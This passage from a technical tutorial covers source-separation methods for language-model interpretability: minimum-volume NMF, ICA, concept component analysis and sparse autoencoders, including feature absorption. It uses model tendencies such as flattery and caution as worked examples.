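- (0.56, 0.08, 0.52), or 60% flattery, −20% caution and 60% doubt,
- (0, 0.64, 0.44), or −20% flattery, 60% caution and 60% doubt.

All nine numbers are possible rates, the fit is exact, and the mixing weights are non-negative and sum to one. Nothing looks wrong, but each rival source represents the lack of a true tendency. Medical questions contain 50% flattery, 30% caution and 20% doubt, and the rival sources for the lack of each have weights of 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. The lack of flattery has the lowest weight because flattery is the strongest tendency in these questions.

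Checking whether the recovered weights are sufficiently scattered would not help either. The six contexts are 75/25 mixtures of the rival sources, so the recovered weights pass the check, but this shows only that the rival triangle is the unique smallest one. To conclude that it is also the true triangle, the developer would have to know that the true weights are sufficiently scattered.

A pure outcome can correct the error if the developer also requires all rates to be non-negative. Suppose again that the model praises a blank page at a rate of 0.6 under flattery and never under caution or doubt. The rival source with −20% flattery would then need a praise rate of −0.12, which is impossible. Any remaining triangle must have a side along the line where flattery is absent, because two of the contexts lie on that line. The true triangle is the smallest of these.

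### Four or more sources

Lin and colleagues also study the general version of this case. They assume that for every ordered pair of sources, some example mixes only those two, with more than half coming from the first. Their guarantee holds for any share above one half when there are four or more sources, but with three sources the larger share must exceed 2/3.

The volume of the rival simplex helps explain the difference. For K sources, the rival simplex, in which no share exceeds a, has (Ka − 1)^(K−1) times the volume of the true simplex, so it is larger whenever a exceeds 2/K. This threshold is at most one half when K is four or more.

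However, the assumption becomes more demanding as K grows. Unless some examples are pure, it requires K(K − 1) examples, which is 12 for four sources and 90 for ten, and each must contain only two of the sources. Lin and colleagues leave open whether mixtures of three or more sources could replace these examples.

A tendency that is present in every context biases the estimates in a predictable way. Suppose every context contains at least 10% caution, but the mixtures otherwise vary widely. The smallest triangle then has one corner at pure caution, one at 90% flattery and 10% caution, and one at 90% doubt and 10% caution. The method would estimate the refusal rate for flattery at 17%, when the true figure is 10%. It would also estimate the share of caution in medical questions at 22% instead of 30%, because it attributes the remaining caution to the other two sources. To correct this, the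 developer needs some contexts without caution, or outside knowledge of how much caution is always present.

### Finding the smallest simplex

Finding the smallest simplex is NP-hard in general, although *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* cites efficient algorithms for up to four sources. Most practical algorithms improve a starting simplex step by step and can stop at one that is only locally smallest. In the case with six contexts, this can happen at a = 0.7. The true triangle is the smallest, but any slight shift of the rival triangle's sides either enlarges it or leaves out a context, so a search that starts near the rival stays there. The analyst should try several starting points and keep the smallest simplex found.

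Hard enclosure, the most literal approach, requires every example to lie inside. The analyst first subtracts the average example and reduces the data to K − 1 dimensions. The first K − 1 mixing weights of an example x are then Bx + g, where B is a square matrix and g a vector, and the last weight is one minus their sum. The volume is

1 / ((K − 1)! · |det B|),

so the task is to make |det B| as large as possible while all the weights remain non-negative. The constraints are linear in B and g. The determinant is not linear in the whole of B, but it is linear in any single row when the other rows are fixed. An algorithm can therefore update one row at a time, together with its entry in g, by linear programming. Lin and colleagues used such a method in their simulations.

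*A Fast Hyperplane-Based Minimum-Volume Enclosing Simplex Algorithm for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* estimates the smallest simplex from its faces, without calculating volumes. A simplex with K corners has K faces, and K − 1 suitable examples on a face determine it. The algorithm starts from the K purest examples and marks out a separate region around each. For each face, it searches K − 1 of these regions and picks the example closest to the face in each one, so it uses K(K − 1) examples across all faces. The result does not depend on a random start, and it approaches the smallest simplex as the dataset grows.

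### Outliers and soft enclosure

Because a hard enclosure has to contain every example, one faulty measurement can move its corners. Suppose the developer has a pure context for each of the three tendencies, and a faulty one with rates (0.64, 0.48, 0.04). The faulty context lies outside the true triangle because its share of doubt would have to be −20%. The smallest triangle around all four contexts has 44% more area than the true one, and the corners for flattery and caution move to (1.06, 0.06, 0.10) and (0.22, 0.90, −0.02). The problem is visible here because rates can't be above 1 or below 0, but activations can take any value, so this check wouldn't work for them.

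Ordinary noise has a similar effect. It pushes some of the examples near each face out of the true simplex, and a hard enclosure expands to include them. This is a serious problem with many sources, because a noisy example is then likely to fall outside at least one face.

Soft enclosure lets examples lie outside the simplex but penalizes them for it. *A Variable Splitting Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Linear Spectral Unmixing* (Bioucas-Dias, 2009) introduced SISAL, a fast algorithm of this kind. It replaces the rule against negative weights with a penalty that is zero for a non-negative weight and grows in proportion to the size of a negative one. As the parameter λ increases, the penalty gets stronger and the method approaches hard enclosure. If λ is too small, the simplex cuts off genuine examples near its corners. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues illustrate how allowing a few violations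 can bring the simplex close to the true one when hard enclosure would make it too large.

*SISAL Revisited* (2021) describes the algorithm as fast and reasonably accurate, but notes that λ needs tuning and affects how well the method handles noise. The original derivation assumed noise-free data, and the algorithm's success with noisy data had only an intuitive explanation.

### Volume-penalised NMF

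The third approach fits W and H together and adds a penalty for volume. Vu Thanh minimises

½‖X − WH‖² + (λ/2) log det(WᵀW + δI).

The first term measures misfit, so the sources need not enclose the data exactly. The second term is small when the sources lie close together, and λ sets the balance between the two. The small positive number δ keeps the logarithm from going to minus infinity when one source is a combination of the others. The determinant of WᵀW measures the volume of the simplex formed by the sources and the origin. If the weights of each example sum to one and the fit is exact, minimising this volume gives the same sources as minimising the volume of the simplex with only the sources as corners.

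The method also needs a rule for scale. Otherwise, it could shrink every source and enlarge the weights to compensate, which would reduce the volume without changing the fit. The three common rules require one of the following to sum to one: the weights in each example, the weights of each source across all examples, or the entries of each source.

Without noise, all three rules give the true sources if the weights are sufficiently scattered and the other assumptions hold. With noise, the choice of rule can matter a great deal. Leplat, Gillis and Ang (2019) compared the second and third rules on single-microphone recordings in *Blind Audio Source Separation with Minimum-Volume Beta-Divergence NMF*. They found that the third rule, which fixes the sum of each source's entries, was much less sensitive to noise. The second rule makes each source's weights sum to one across all examples, so loud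 or frequent sources get large columns in W and rare ones get small columns. The volume penalty then depends mostly on the common sources, which is a reason for a developer looking for a rare behaviour to avoid this rule.

Fixing the sum of each source's entries also allows contexts to vary in intensity, because the data may fill a cone. This works less well for activations, because their positive and negative entries can cancel. An analyst can instead require the weights in each example to sum to one, but must first remove differences in intensity. A wrong mixing law is harder to correct. According to *Spectral Variability Aware Blind Hyperspectral Image Unmixing Based on Convex Geometry*, volume methods should fail when mixing is strongly nonlinear, since the data then no longer fill a simplex.

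Leplat and colleagues also report that when they set K too high, their method reduced the surplus sources to zero, whereas ordinary NMF and a version that favours sparse weights did not. A volume penalty may therefore help in choosing K, though their evidence comes from audio.

### A guarantee for noisy data

Lin and colleagues proved their theorems for noise-free data and left noise to future work. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* covered the noisy case in 2025. Its method selects the pair W and H with the smallest det(WᵀW) among all pairs that reproduce every example to within an error of ε, using non-negative weights that sum to one.

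Weights that are only just sufficiently scattered are not enough here. They extend so little beyond the ball that an error of ε can hide the difference, and a rotated simplex may then fit equally well. The paper therefore uses an expanded scattering condition, which requires the uniform purity to be at least 1/p for some p below √(K − 1). The weights are barely scattered when p is close to √(K − 1), and every source has a pure example when p is 1. Let q = √(K − p²), and let σ and ‖W‖ be the smallest and largest singular values of W. For three or more sources, the theorem applies if

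ε ≤ C₁ · (min(q, √2) − 1)² · (σ/K^4.5) · (q²/p²),

where C₁ is a constant. Every recovered source is then within a distance of

C₂ · ‖W‖ · √( ε/min(q² − 1, 1) · (K^3.5/σ) · (p²/q²) )

of a different true source, where C₂ is another constant.

The paper does not give values for C₁ and C₂, so a developer cannot use the theorem to calculate a required number of runs. The theorem still shows that, in the case with six contexts, 80/20 mixtures can tolerate about 19 times as much noise as 70/30 mixtures before the guarantee fails. At the uniform purity of the 80/20 mixtures, going from three sources to ten divides the tolerated noise by about 11 if σ stays the same. Because ε is the largest error in any example, a single bad measurement can make the noise too large for the theorem to apply.

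The bound on the sources scales with the square root of the sampling error ε, which itself falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many runs. If every source has a nearly pure example, a second theorem in the paper gives a bound in which the contribution of noise is proportional to ε, so halving that contribution takes only four times as many runs. It is still unknown whether either bound can be improved. Both also assume that the analyst has found the true minimum, and it is not known whether the expanded condition makes that search easier.

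When pure examples exist, the paper's comparison favours SPA with preconditioning, whose error bound is smaller than the minimum-volume method's by a factor of about K√K. Plain SPA can do worse than the minimum-volume method if some sources are nearly combinations of others.

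## Separating sources that vary independently

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the rows of H are statistically independent and that at most one source has weights that follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Unlike minimum-volume methods, it doesn't need examples that reach every face of the simplex. It also accepts data of any sign, so it can be used on activations.

### Centre, whiten, rotate

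ICA usually has three steps.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average example from every column of X.
2. Whiten the data by multiplying each example by a matrix V that makes the measurements uncorrelated, each with variance one. If there are more measurements than sources, this step also reduces the data to K dimensions.
3. Rotate the whitened data until the coordinates are as non-Gaussian as possible. Each coordinate then estimates one row of H.

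To see why only a rotation remains after whitening, scale the sources so that every row of H has variance one. Independent weights are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix of an example's weights h is the identity matrix I, and that of x = Wh is WWᵀ. Whitening then gives

V(WWᵀ)Vᵀ = (VW)(VW)ᵀ = I,

which means that VW is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. As *FastICA with Learned Scores from the Empirical Characteristic Function* (2026) notes, this reduces the number of unknowns from K² to K(K − 1)/2. With three sources, three angles remain instead of nine matrix entries.

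Suppose flattery and caution vary independently, each spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The data then fill a parallelogram with sides along the two sources. Whitening turns the parallelogram into a square tilted at an unknown angle, and the third step lines up the square's sides with the axes.

If both weights are Gaussian, whitening produces a round cloud instead. Two independent standard Gaussian variables keep the same distribution under any rotation, so no amount of data can reveal the angle (*Independent vector analysis*, 2025). By Comon's theorem, as stated in *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013), W is identifiable up to order and scale if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

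*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes the theorem as a rephrasing of an older result by Darmois and Skitovich. They showed that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. A wrong rotation spreads at least two sources across more than one coordinate each, so the coordinates can be independent only if those sources are Gaussian.

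ICA also does not determine the sign of each source, so a person has to decide which end of a component means more flattery. Centring the data also removes the zero point. ICA therefore shows how flattery varies between examples, but not whether a given example is, say, 50% flattery.

### The FastICA update

A sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, and the third step relies on this. Excess kurtosis is a common measure of how far a variable is from Gaussian. It is the average fourth power of the variable, after scaling to mean zero and variance one, minus 3, which gives zero for a Gaussian. A tendency that is fully on in 10% of examples and off in the rest has an excess kurtosis of 5.1, while an equal blend of two such independent tendencies has 2.6. The analyst can therefore look for directions where excess kurtosis peaks.

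FastICA, which Hyvärinen published in 1999, does this without trying every angle. It starts from a random unit vector b and repeats

b ← mean[z·g(bᵀz)] − mean[g′(bᵀz)]·b, then b ← b/‖b‖,

where z is a whitened example, the means run over all examples, g is a nonlinear function and g′ is its derivative. With g(u) = u³, the update maximises the size of the kurtosis. If c is the coefficient of a source in b and κ is that source's excess kurtosis, each round replaces c by κc³ before rescaling. With two sources of equal kurtosis and starting coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6, the coefficients become 0.92 and 0.39, then 0.997 and 0.07. After a third round, the second is only 0.0004.

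Fourth powers make kurtosis sensitive to outliers, so analysts often use g(u) = tanh(u) instead. To find all the sources, they update K vectors in parallel and make them perpendicular again after each round. The iteration can converge to a wrong answer. *A study of the fixed points and spurious solutions of the FastICA algorithm* (2014) examines this problem.

### When the weights depend on each other

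Weights that sum to one cannot be independent. Their total never varies, so its variance is zero. If all K weights have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then

Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ² = 0, so ρ = −1/(K − 1).

The correlation is −1 for two sources, −0.5 for three and −0.11 for ten.

In the three-tendency case, the centred examples lie in a plane, so ICA can return only two components for three sources. Even those two may be arbitrary. If the contexts cover the triangle evenly, whitening makes the triangle equilateral, and the data then have the same excess kurtosis in every direction, so kurtosis can't be used to choose a rotation.

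Dropping the sum-to-one rule does not guarantee independence either. For example, caution and doubt might both rise on medical questions. Suppose their weights have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. ICA always returns uncorrelated components, and even in the uncorrelated pair closest to the true weights, each component has a correlation of 0.26 with the other tendency. Removing the "caution" component would then remove some doubt too.

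Remote sensing researchers debated this problem after some proposed ICA for satellite images. In 2005, Nascimento and Dias tested ICA on simulated and real mixtures. Its accuracy tended to improve with more sources, less noise and more variation in the materials' spectra, but it always got some sources wrong. The improvement with more sources fits the formula above, since the forced correlation shrinks as K grows.

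Their later method, dependent component analysis, models the dependence directly. It describes the weights with a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, which only produce non-negative weights that sum to one, and fits the sources and these distributions together by maximum likelihood. A developer could use it to estimate proportions of tendencies, but the estimates would depend on how well Dirichlet distributions describe those proportions across contexts. The same name also refers to methods that allow dependence within groups of sources but not between groups.

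### Nonlinear mixing and a second observed variable

Independence is also not enough to identify the sources when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that there are always infinitely many ways to separate a nonlinear mixture into independent components.

In one false solution, the first component is the percentile of a context's agreement rate among all contexts, and the second is the percentile of its refusal rate among contexts with the same agreement rate. With continuous data, the second component is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever the first one is, so the two are independent. But the first is just the agreement rate on a new scale, so it still mixes flattery, caution and doubt. Swapping the agreement and refusal rates gives another false solution.

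A second observed variable, such as time or context, can rule these solutions out. The sources must be independent within each context, and their distributions must differ between contexts. The percentiles above are independent when all contexts are pooled, but are usually dependent within some of them.

Hyvärinen and Morioka used this idea in 2016 by cutting a time series into segments and training a network to guess which segment each data point came from. If the sources change enough between segments, the network's features are a linear mixture of simple functions of the individual sources, and linear ICA can then try to separate those functions. Khemakhem and others showed in 2020 that if k parameters of each of K sources' distributions change with the context, this kind of method requires at least Kk + 1 contexts in which they change in sufficiently different ways. Three tendencies whose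 means and variances both change would need at least seven contexts.

For a language model, the second variable could be the system prompt, the topic or the position in the conversation. The variable has to change how much of each tendency is present without changing how the tendencies combine to produce the measurements. A system prompt with an instruction to be frank would probably reduce flattery, but its words would also affect the activations directly. The stage of training is a worse choice, because training changes how the tendencies combine.

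### ICA on language-model activations

ICA suits activations better because they don't have weights that must sum to one. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) tested it as an alternative to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that needs less compute. SAEs are small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Liu and Han reason that a direction that responds only to certain text should look less Gaussian than a random one.

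They used three small models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected one million activations from varied text. Ordinary FastICA converged on only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, and two changes raised this to 10. They divided each activation by its length to limit the influence of outliers, and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had converged. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components, starting from the layer's full dimension (768 in GPT-2 Small). Fixing the length of every activation makes the weights slightly dependent, much as fixing a sum does.

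Liu and Han then labelled 150 randomly chosen components that had settled, 50 from each model. They found a usable label for 142 and were highly confident in 127. A second expert, who could see the first labels, wrote new test prompts for those 127 and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. One component in GPT-2 Small responded to "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in a sentence about a bank but stayed near zero in a sentence about a library, so it seems to track financial context rather than a single word.

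Of the 150 components, 98 responded mainly to particular words, short phrases or surface features such as initial letters. Others followed topics or repetition, but none of the labels described a tendency like flattery or caution. Liu and Han found that more non-Gaussian components tended to need less context, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A behavioural tendency that depends on a whole conversation may therefore be less non-Gaussian and harder for ICA to find.

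The comparison with public SAEs used two kinds of test:

- In sparse probing, a simple classifier had to recognise a category of text from a few components. ICA was competitive with the SAEs, and it beat principal component analysis, which picks directions of high variance.
- In targeted perturbation, the researchers set the components most associated with one category to zero. They then checked whether this disrupted the recognition of that category more than the recognition of others. ICA did better than the SAEs when they removed a small or medium number of components, but the SAEs caught up or overtook it when they removed many.

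Liu and Han caution that the second test can be sensitive to its settings.

ICA and the SAEs found partly different directions. Most ICA components had a moderate cosine similarity with the nearest SAE direction. Among the examples that Liu and Han describe in detail, it ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.7. ICA can't return more components than the layer has dimensions, so Liu and Han recommend it as a first look before training a larger dictionary.

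These results show that non-Gaussian directions are often readable, but not that they are independent sources. Daubechies and others argued in 2009 that ICA works on brain scans because it picks out sparse components, not independent ones. ICA may work on activations for the same reason, since a component that responds to a few words is both sparse and strongly non-Gaussian.

### Concepts as log-probabilities

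Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from a theory of what activations contain, and they allow the sources to depend on each other. They define a concept as a hidden variable with a few possible values, such as past or present tense. Their theorem states that the activation f in the last layer is approximately

f ≈ A·[log p(z₁ | text); …; log p(z_L | text)] + b,

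where z₁ to z_L are the concepts, A is a mixing matrix and b is a constant. There is one entry for each possible value of each concept. If the text makes past tense 90% likely, for instance, the entries for past and present are −0.11 and −2.30. A plays the role of W, and the log-probabilities are the mixing weights.

The derivation compares two descriptions of the next token. A language model computes its log-probability as an inner product of f with a vector for that token, minus a term shared by all tokens. In the theory, the same probability comes from the concepts. Subtracting the equations for two tokens removes the shared term, and enough such differences allow the researchers to solve for f. This needs three conditions:

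1. If f has m dimensions, there must be m + 1 tokens whose vectors differ in m independent directions. Liu and colleagues relate this to the diversity that nonlinear ICA needs, so the next token serves as a second observed variable.
2. The text must almost determine the value of every concept. The log-probability of a combination of concepts is then close to the sum of their separate log-probabilities.
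3. The probabilities of the concepts must differ very little between one next token and another.

The proof has a gap, however. It uses the third condition to discard an error term, but the lemma it cites is about the concept term, which the theorem keeps, and shows that this term also tends to zero. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the concepts contribute more to f than the error does, so the case for the method depends mainly on its tests.

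Even if the formula holds, many combinations of A and log-probabilities give the same activations. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that only a few concept values are likely for any text. They train an autoencoder with 32,768 features, far more than the number of dimensions in the activation. A log-probability of zero means a value is certain, so they penalise a smooth substitute for the exponential of each feature rather than the feature itself.

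To test the method, they used 27 concepts with word pairs such as "accept" and "accepts", or "actor" and "actress". For each concept, they trained a classifier on the pairs and matched its output to one of the unsupervised features. The table gives the average correlation for one version of their method and for the best of the SAEs they tried:

| Model | Concept Component Analysis | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
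| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The advantage is consistent but modest. Liu and colleagues chose their preferred versions partly by scores on the same 27 concepts, which may favour their method. In a simulation with five dependent binary variables, the correlations were 0.81 for their method and 0.64 for an SAE. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, their method often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant.

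They also checked the second condition by measuring how uncertain a classifier remained about each of the 27 concepts. In the two larger Pythia models, the uncertainty was mostly below 0.15 bits, where one bit is a pure guess between two values. But the form of a word is much easier to determine than whether an answer comes from flattery or doubt. Another 23 concepts included politeness and certainty, again with word pairs such as "maybe" and "definitely". These pairs test whether activations represent the meaning of words, not whether they represent the model's own tendency to flatter or hedge.

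Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the linear mixture. They don't know whether A meets the conditions under which sparsity would make the individual concepts identifiable.

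## Separating more sources than there are measurements

ICA returns at most one component per dimension of a layer, but under the superposition hypothesis, a language model represents more concepts than its layers have dimensions. Sparse dictionary learning can find more sources than measurements if only a few sources have nonzero weights in each example. Its best-known form for neural networks is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

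### Two tendencies in one neuron

Superposition depends on features being rare. Suppose a single neuron stores two tendencies, with flattery raising its value and caution lowering it. If only one is active at a time, a value of 0.8 means 0.8 of flattery, and −0.5 means 0.5 of caution. ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, can recover both. Applying it to the neuron's value gives flattery, and applying it to the value with its sign reversed gives caution.

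The readings are wrong only when both tendencies are active. If flattery is active at 0.8 and caution at 0.5, the neuron's value is 0.3, so the readings are 0.3 for flattery and zero for caution. Researchers call this interference. If each tendency is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the other, interference affects one token in 10,000. Shi and colleagues report that as two features stored in one dimension become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers almost all of their variance, while every linear readout misses at least half of it.

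In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements in training. The networks compressed a list of feature values h into fewer dimensions, as x = Wh, and then rebuilt it as ReLU(Wᵀx + b). In one regime, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, along overlapping directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures the resulting interference by the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW, which are small when few features share the space and substantial when many do.

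### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

The equation is still X = WH, but W now has more columns than rows. Researchers call it a dictionary. Sparse dictionary learning minimises

‖X − WH‖², with at most s non-zero entries in each column of H.

This problem is NP-hard, so classical algorithms alternate between finding sparse weights for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for the current weights. One method for finding the weights, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the direction most similar to the activation and subtracts the best fit. It then picks the direction most similar to what is left, refits all the picks together, and subtracts the new fit, continuing for up to s picks in total. Another method replaces the limit s with a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Like the volume penalty, this penalty requires a fixed scale, so analysts fix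 the length of the dictionary's columns.

These searches are slow for the billions of tokens that researchers use on language models. An SAE replaces the search with a trained function:

encoder: h = σ(Ax + b), decoder: x̂ = Wh + c.

The encoder estimates the weights in one step, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them. In the original version, σ is ReLU and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|h_k|, where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. In the top-k version, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained an SAE with 16,896 directions on the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small, and about 36 directions were active per token on average. Sparse shift autoencoders apply a similar idea to differences between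 activations.

### When the dictionary is known

Even with a known dictionary, an activation may have more than one sparse explanation. Suppose a layer has three dimensions and four sources:

- flattery: (1, 0, 0)
- caution: (0, 1, 0)
- doubt: (0, 0, 1)
- politeness: (1, 1, −1)

If only one source is active at a time, the developer can always identify it, because no two directions lie on the same line. But if two sources are active, the activation (1, 1, 0) could be either flattery plus caution or doubt plus politeness. Both explanations use two sources with weights of one, so the developer cannot use sparsity to choose between them.

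The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. In the example, any three columns are independent, but flattery + caution − doubt − politeness = 0, so the spark is 4. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that if the spark exceeds 2s, no activation has two different explanations with at most s active sources each. Subtracting one such explanation from the other would give a combination of at most 2s columns that adds up to zero, which a spark above 2s rules out. The example meets this condition for s = 1 but not for s = 2.

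When sources outnumber measurements, the spark is at most M + 1, so the condition can cover at most M/2 active sources. A dictionary of random directions almost certainly reaches this limit. But computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard, so analysts use substitutes, such as checking that every pair of directions has an absolute cosine below 1/(2s − 1). This test is too strict for language models. With 40 active sources, every absolute cosine would have to be below 0.013, but any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.03.

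The restricted isometry property is less demanding for random dictionaries. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every sufficiently sparse h, where δ is small. In other words, any few directions must be almost perpendicular as a group. Random dictionaries usually satisfy it when M is larger than a constant times s·log(K/s), which is about 185 for 40 active sources out of 4,096. Sparse optimisation can then find the weights. A single linear readout would need a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in s, according to Shi and colleagues.

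### When the dictionary is unknown

Learning the dictionary also requires varied examples, because sources that always occur in the same ratio look like a single source. If the examples vary enough, the data are noise-free and the spark is above 2s, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites several proofs that dictionary learning can recover the true dictionary from such data.

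Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, study whether two SAEs trained on the same data will agree. They prove that the dictionaries and weights of both SAEs nearly match if both rebuild almost every activation closely and three further conditions hold:

- The directions active in any two examples satisfy the restricted isometry property.
- For every source, some pairs of examples share that source and no other.
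- The weights vary enough within each set of active sources.

Agreement is necessary for finding the true sources, but not sufficient. Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still assign different weights. With the four-source dictionary, for example, one SAE could decompose (1, 1, 0) into flattery and caution, and the other into doubt and politeness.

### Why a one-step encoder falls short

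These guarantees require accurate sparse weights, which an ordinary SAE's encoder may be unable to produce. Take three sources with directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ at equal angles in a plane, so that d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. The spark is only 3, but if weights must be non-negative and at most two sources are active, each activation still has exactly one explanation. The correct weights for three activations are:

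| Activation | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ + d₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d₁ + d₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway between these two | ½ | 0 | 0 |

To find the weight of d₁, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant and applies ReLU. For the first two activations, the value before ReLU must be 1. It is then also 1 halfway between them, where the correct weight is ½, so training cannot make the encoder correct at all three points.

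O'Neill and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two or more sources can be active and sources outnumber dimensions, a one-step encoder must get some sparse combinations wrong, even when compressed sensing, the theory behind sparse optimisation, guarantees that they are recoverable. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. The proof rules out only an encoder that recovers every sparse combination, so it does not contradict earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can succeed on particular distributions or when training starts near the right answer.

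O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with other methods on artificial data with 16 sources, 8 dimensions and 3 active sources per example. When they trained encoders directly on the true weights, the correlation with those weights was about 0.1 higher for an encoder with an extra layer than for the SAE. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, optimising the weights for each example worked best. When they supplied neither, classical sparse coding beat the SAE by about 10% on both weights and dictionary.

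One argument for keeping the encoder simple is that a stronger one might extract features the network does not use. O'Neill and colleagues reply that in GPT-2 Small, features from an encoder with an extra layer had a median interpretability score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the SAE. This only partly answers the concern, because a feature can be interpretable even if the network does not use it.

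Nelson and colleagues tried to close the gap with an encoder that repeats

h ← top-k(Sh + A(x − b))

five times, starting from h = 0. S is a learned matrix that lets each round correct for interference from the directions already chosen. They tested it on artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and 40 active sources, and compared SAEs trained from different random starts:

| SAE | Squared error | Mean cosine between matched directions | Overlap of active sets |
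|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Negative weights allowed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Penalty on overlapping directions added | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The comparison puts the ordinary SAE at a disadvantage because half of the true weights were negative. An SAE without negative weights needs two opposite directions for each source, so it needed 8,192 directions but had only 4,096. The second row gives better evidence about the encoder. When the researchers applied orthogonal matching pursuit to those dictionaries, the overlap of active sets rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so the directions were already good and the encoder was the main obstacle. On real activations, the five-step encoder reduced the error but did not increase agreement between SAEs.

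### When the wrong dictionary is sparser

A better encoder does not help if the wrong dictionary scores better on the training objective. Suppose flattery is active on 10% of tokens, and praise for the user's work is active on half of those tokens and nowhere else. The true dictionary has one direction for flattery and one for praise, while a false dictionary has one for flattery and one for the two combined.

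| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Active directions, true dictionary | Active directions, false dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery without praise | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Flattery with praise | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Average per token | | **0.15** | **0.10** |

If flattery and praise have the same strength whenever they are active, both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so minimising either the number of active directions or the usual penalty on the size of the weights selects the false one. With perpendicular directions of length one and true weights of one, the average penalty is 0.15 for the true dictionary and 0.12 for the false one, leaving out the factor λ. The theorem on agreement between SAEs does not apply, because no two examples share only praise.

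The false dictionary still contains the correct direction for flattery, and a developer who inspected the examples that activate it would find only flattery. But the direction is inactive on half of all flattering tokens. A monitor based on it would miss those tokens, and removing it would leave their flattery unchanged.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They first produced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active on 25% of examples and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features appeared only together with the common one, the SAE learned the false pair. Superposition could not have been the cause, because there were more dimensions than features. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training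 loss in this setting.

They then found the same pattern in public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One direction seemed to represent "starts with S" and identified such words with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). But it was inactive on the word "short", where a separate direction for "short" was active instead. That direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with "starts with S", about one fifth of the main direction's, but on this word it was about five times as strong as the main direction usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting the "short" direction to zero strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from this direction, setting the rest to zero had no significant effect.

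To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter a supervised classifier recognised but the SAE's first-letter directions missed. They counted a case as absorption only if one other direction, partly aligned with the classifier's, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The count is probably too low because it excludes cases where several directions absorb a feature together.

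### What a perfectly trained SAE would find

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study the best possible solution for a simplified SAE with no constants b and c, no sparsity penalty, and one matrix shared by the encoder and decoder. They show that if the sources that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular shapes such as triangles, the best encoder reads each source along its true direction. For three sources at equal angles, this encoder turns true weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.3, 0 and 0. They also prove that the SAE recovers the true weights when the sources are so rare that more than one is almost never active.

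Cui and colleagues conclude that full separation is mathematically impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. But their example combines two kinds of loss. Since the three directions add up to zero, the weights (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce exactly the same activation, so no method could distinguish them using only the activation. The SAE causes only the further drop to (0.3, 0, 0).

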